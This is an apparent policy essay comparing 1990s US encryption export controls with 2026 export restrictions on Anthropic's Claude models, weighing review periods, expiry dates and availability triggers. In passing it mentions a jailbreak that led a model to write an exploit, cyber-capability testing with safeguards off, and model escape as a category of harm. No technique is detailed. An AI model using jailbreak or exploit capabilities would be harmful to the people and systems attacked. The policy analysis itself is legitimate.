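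### The bargain of 1996

Officials then tried to get key recovery through the export rules. On 1 October 1996 Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years from January 1997 if they committed to adding key recovery. Each company gave the government a plan with milestones, and officials checked its progress every six months before renewing the permission. From 1999 companies would no longer be allowed to export 56-bit products that lacked key recovery. The offer divided the industry. IBM led an alliance of 11 companies to develop the technology, while other companies wanted the controls lifted without conditions.

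Customers had some use for spare keys to stored files, because a company may need to open the encrypted files of an employee who has left. They seldom needed spare keys to messages in transit, because the sender could send the message again. The government wanted the keys to messages too, within two hours of asking, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, warned that such a system would be expensive and would create stores of keys for thieves and corrupt insiders to attack.

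The deadline also put more pressure on the government than on the companies. If most companies missed it, officials would have to either halt exports that foreign customers already relied on or drop their condition. They dropped the condition in September 1998, three months before the deadline.

The Commerce Department made a similar exchange with Anthropic in June 2026. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited the company's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releases and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic has a better chance of keeping its promises than the software companies had, since it can run tests and send reports without selling customers a product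 they don't want. But almost anything could count as a change in circumstances, so the company faces an indefinite threat that the requirement will return.

### The industry coalition and the SAFE bill

New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a sustained campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technologists from across the political spectrum. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition formed in 1998, included both software makers and the National Rifle Association, which disliked the idea of the government holding keys to private property.

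The coalition mainly backed the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, sponsored with Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. It would have guaranteed Americans the right to use any encryption, barred the government from requiring key recovery, and lifted export controls on most mass-market products. But in September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee rewrote the bill to require police access to encryption products sold inside the United States. The Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment by 35 votes to 16. Several committees had produced rival versions, and House leaders never scheduled a vote.

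Goodlatte introduced the bill again in February 1999. By that summer, 258 of the 435 House members had signed on as co-sponsors, 40 more than a majority. New America's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) compares this support to a lopsided House vote against encryption backdoors in 2015. President Clinton could still have blocked the bill, because overriding a veto would have taken 290 votes. But a veto would have been awkward while Gore was running for president and seeking support in the computer industry. On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would lift most of the controls itself, and the bill never reached a vote.

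### Why officials gave way

The September 1998 changes let companies export 56-bit products after a single review and sell stronger ones to insurers, some other businesses and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The 1999 announcement extended this to encryption of any key length for most users outside a few embargoed countries. Commerce published a draft rule and broadened parts of it after criticism from companies, privacy groups and internet advocates, according to the Congressional Research Service. The final rule appeared on 14 January 2000.

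Participants disagreed about why the government relaxed its encryption export controls. *On 40-bit encryption* (Harris, 2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list, gives most of the credit to Bernstein's lawsuit over source code. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the change to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. Most of the internal deliberations are not public, but the timing and contents of the new rules favour some explanations over others.

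The lawsuit plausibly explains the exemption for published source code, because Bernstein's victory of May 1999 still stood when the administration made its announcement. It is a weaker explanation for the looser rules on compiled programs, which companies such as Microsoft sold. The judges had expressly declined to rule on those, so officials could have satisfied the court by freeing source code alone.

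Foreign products left officials with less to lose from relaxing controls by 1999, but they don't explain why the change came that year, because strong programs had been available abroad since 1992 and the 1996 order had required officials to disregard them.

Electronic commerce explains more of the decision to relax the controls. Officials had already made exceptions for banks and several other kinds of business. As ordinary businesses moved online, nearly any company could claim to need the same treatment, and a rule with so many exceptions became hard to administer. Online trade also gave the companies asking for relief far more political weight than they had in 1993.

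The intelligence and defence agencies also changed their position, though perhaps not their opinion. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, helped present the 1999 policy to the press. In return, the administration asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators get around encryption. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, write that police and intelligence agencies expected to lose sources because of commercial encryption. Yet the government did not restore the controls after the attacks of 2001, when the agencies were well placed to ask for them. A senator who called for mandatory government access to encrypted messages dropped the idea within weeks.

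The SAFE bill seems the best explanation for why the change came in September 1999, and online commerce seems the best explanation for why the bill had so many supporters. The agencies' influence is clearest in the controls that the new rule kept.

### What remained after 2000

The 2000 rule divided products into retail ones, such as browsers, and everything else. After a review, companies could sell retail products to anyone outside the embargoed countries, including foreign governments. They could sell other products to private buyers, but still needed a licence to sell them to most foreign governments. The table lists each surviving control and what a similar rule might require for a cyber-capable AI model.

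| Control | For encryption | For a cyber-capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review | The exporter described the product once and could usually ship it 30 days later | The government tests each new model, with safeguards on and off, for up to 30 days |
| Reports | The exporter reported sales of some products twice a year | The provider reports which organisations have the strong version, and any serious misuse |
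| Licences for governments | The exporter needed one to sell non-retail products to most foreign governments | The provider needs one to serve a ministry, army or spy agency outside an agreed group of allies |
| Embargoes | The exporter needed a licence for any sale to a few countries | The same |

Officials kept loosening these controls. In October 2000 they stopped requiring reports on common operating systems, browsers and email programs, and companies now classify many products themselves. Products for breaking encryption have stayed in a stricter class.

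Rules like these would have handled Fable much better than the June ban did. Commerce could have reopened its review when Amazon reported the jailbreak, and hospitals and programmers could have kept working in the meantime. A 30-day limit would also put the burden on officials, who would have to object in time or let the release go ahead. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th and the 21st Centuries* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) favours shifting much of the burden away from exporters in this way.

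The encryption controls that remained after officials relaxed the rules would be too loose for the newest version of Mythos. They let private foreign buyers get strong products without a licence because officials had given up trying to keep those products scarce. Chinese military intelligence, which Lutnick named as a concern, would be unlikely to apply in its own name, but it could use a private company as a front. One successful order would be enough to obtain an exploit. Close vetting of every customer therefore makes sense while no comparable model is freely available. Once one is, the government could rely on review, reports and a few licences.

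The review also delays release. If rivals keep working at the same pace, 30 days of testing uses up between a seventh and a quarter of a four-to-seven-month lead. Government testers could avoid some of that delay by starting earlier, on unfinished versions.

### Lobbying in June 2026

The security professionals who wrote to Lutnick on 14 June asked him to lift the order, but they did not object to regulation as such. They also wanted the government to commit to an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks. AI Village, the hacker group that helped draft the letter, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* that nations have a right to regulate their companies. Poireault lists Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, and the head of the security company Sophos among the first 54 signers. Reuters soon counted more than 80, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe.

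Anthropic took its case to the Commerce Department the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026) reports that the company's senior technical staff went to Washington and that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined the meeting. Lutnick also held regular calls with the company. Nothing public shows whether the open letter affected these talks, or whether officials cared only about the repaired safeguards.

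Private talks ended the ban far sooner than a published rule could have, but other companies learned nothing about what would satisfy the department. The 1999 encryption draft at least let critics see the terms and get some of them changed. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also criticises the repeated reversals.

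The government continued to handle model releases privately after the ban ended. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request, then got the administration's approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank warns that a president could use such secret approvals to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had.

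### Companies that asked for regulation

The encryption industry wanted less government control. Even IBM's alliance accepted key recovery mainly to get better export terms. By contrast, some AI companies have asked for tougher laws, and Anthropic has gone furthest. When its CEO, Dario Amodei, called on 10 June for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, was milder because its evaluator could not stop a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

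Encryption sellers thought wider use made the public safer, while Anthropic says its strongest models could do great harm in the wrong hands. Self-interest may also lead Anthropic to favor regulation, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits that would strain a smaller rival, and a statutory process would protect it from another sudden letter.

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) set out options for lawmakers. An agency could act if a developer skipped required tests, or if an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, halt new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court, let it issue emergency orders that would lapse unless a judge upheld them, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic also suggested that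 the government explore licensing evaluators, rate them, and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with Commerce and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. They could take payment from the developers they checked.

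Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes a lawyer's warning that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

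Hashim thinks the draft reads like the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. The suspicion is reasonable, because the terms would have suited Anthropic in June. Commerce would have had to show a judge that Fable made a billion-dollar attack imminent, using a report whose results eight other models could reproduce, and it would almost certainly have lost. But the same standard of proof could also protect a dangerous model, since it is hard to prove that a cyberattack is imminent before it starts. An emergency order that lapsed unless a judge approved it, as the June framework suggested, would let officials act on weaker evidence for a short time.

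Companies face legal risks when they try to settle such questions among themselves. American law generally protects rivals who lobby the government together, so the SAFE coalition ran little risk, but it does not protect rivals who agree to hold back products. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement. A shared scale for describing jailbreaks should be fairly safe, but a pact to withdraw any model above a certain score would be riskier unless the government required it. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation. A company that expects investigators to read its records may share less about its failures, even with partners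 who could help fix them.

### An expiry date

An expiry date shifts the burden of proof from companies that want a restriction removed to officials who want to keep it. The date has little effect if officials can renew the restriction with a signature. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the Commerce Department's export controls, expired in August 1994, but President Clinton kept its rules in force by declaring a national emergency. By contrast, the Wassenaar limit on mass-market encryption lapsed in December 2000 because renewing it required every member's agreement.

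If Congress had made the 40-bit limit of 1992 expire every two years unless members voted to renew it, officials could probably have won renewal in 1994, since nobody had yet publicly broken an exportable key. In 1996 they would have had to defend the limit a few months after students and volunteers had broken 40-bit keys. Companies might then have been allowed to export stronger encryption three or four years sooner, and the NSA would have lost some of the traffic it could still read.

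A 30-day limit on the June order would have run until 12 July. Lutnick lifted the order before then, but with a limit, customers would have known from the start how long they might have to wait. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress grant a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

A longer restriction on who may use a new model is harder to time. A 120-day limit on Mythos 5, counted from its release, would have ended on 7 October, several weeks before the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on British tests. A 210-day limit would run until 5 January 2027, well after Kimi caught up. Officials would also have to count the limit separately for each new version, or a company's later releases could extend the restriction indefinitely.

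### A trigger tied to free products

Officials could instead end a restriction when anyone can freely get an equivalent product. For encryption, PGP 2.0 would have met this test in 1992, years before most people's email became unreadable to the NSA. Ending the controls only once people encrypted a certain share of their messages would have matched the agency's interest better, but it might have kept the controls in place long after 2000, greatly harming sellers and users.

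Availability is a better trigger for relaxing restrictions on hacking models, because an attacker needs only one copy. Officials would have to choose the test in advance, then run the restricted model and the available one with safeguards off and the same budget. The choice of test matters. Kimi K3 would have ended the restriction on Mythos Preview in July if officials had required one success on the old 32-step network, but not if they had required the last stage of ExploitBench. An expiry date could end the restriction if nobody ran the test.

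Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that could supply a similar trigger for jailbreaks. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

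Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first point, since much weaker models wrote the same exploit. Officials feared that it would help with many other attacks, which testers would have had to check under the second point. A government laboratory should do the scoring, because a developer benefits from a low score.

A trigger for relaxing controls could fail if governments also restrict free models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral standards body certify all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, and that American hosting sites refuse to carry uncertified models. Criminals could still download those from foreign sites, so officials should count a model as available if anyone can get it anywhere, even if American companies are barred from hosting it.

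### Published reasons

Outsiders can test the government's reason for a restriction only if they know what it is. Officials had made their claims about 56-bit keys in public, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation could build a machine to disprove them. Two months after the machine won its first contest, the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit exports. Industry pressure might have produced the same result, but officials could no longer rely on their earlier claims. By contrast, the 1996 order put foreign availability beyond public discussion, and no outside test could change the government's position on it.

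In a letter on 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress, including Obernolte, asked Lutnick what evidence supported the order, whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, what criteria would end the licence requirement, and who would decide. They offered to hear secret details in a classified meeting. Lutnick could have answered most of these questions in public without revealing Amazon's prompts, by describing the ability that worried officials and the fix he wanted, and by publishing the results for Fable and comparable models.

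Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. A published evaluation would have settled that point and shown whether anyone had tried the same task on other models before the letter went out. Anthropic tried it on other models only afterwards. Officials who need to act within hours could publish the evaluation a few days later and let the order lapse if they don't.

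Giving reasons for restrictions would matter even more in regular reviews than in emergencies. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, warned that government checks just before a launch could easily be rushed under pressure to finish, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). She suggested assessing each company's most capable models, including unreleased ones, about every three months. If the government published a summary each time, naming the models still restricted and explaining why, companies would know what to fix and foreign customers would know when to expect access.
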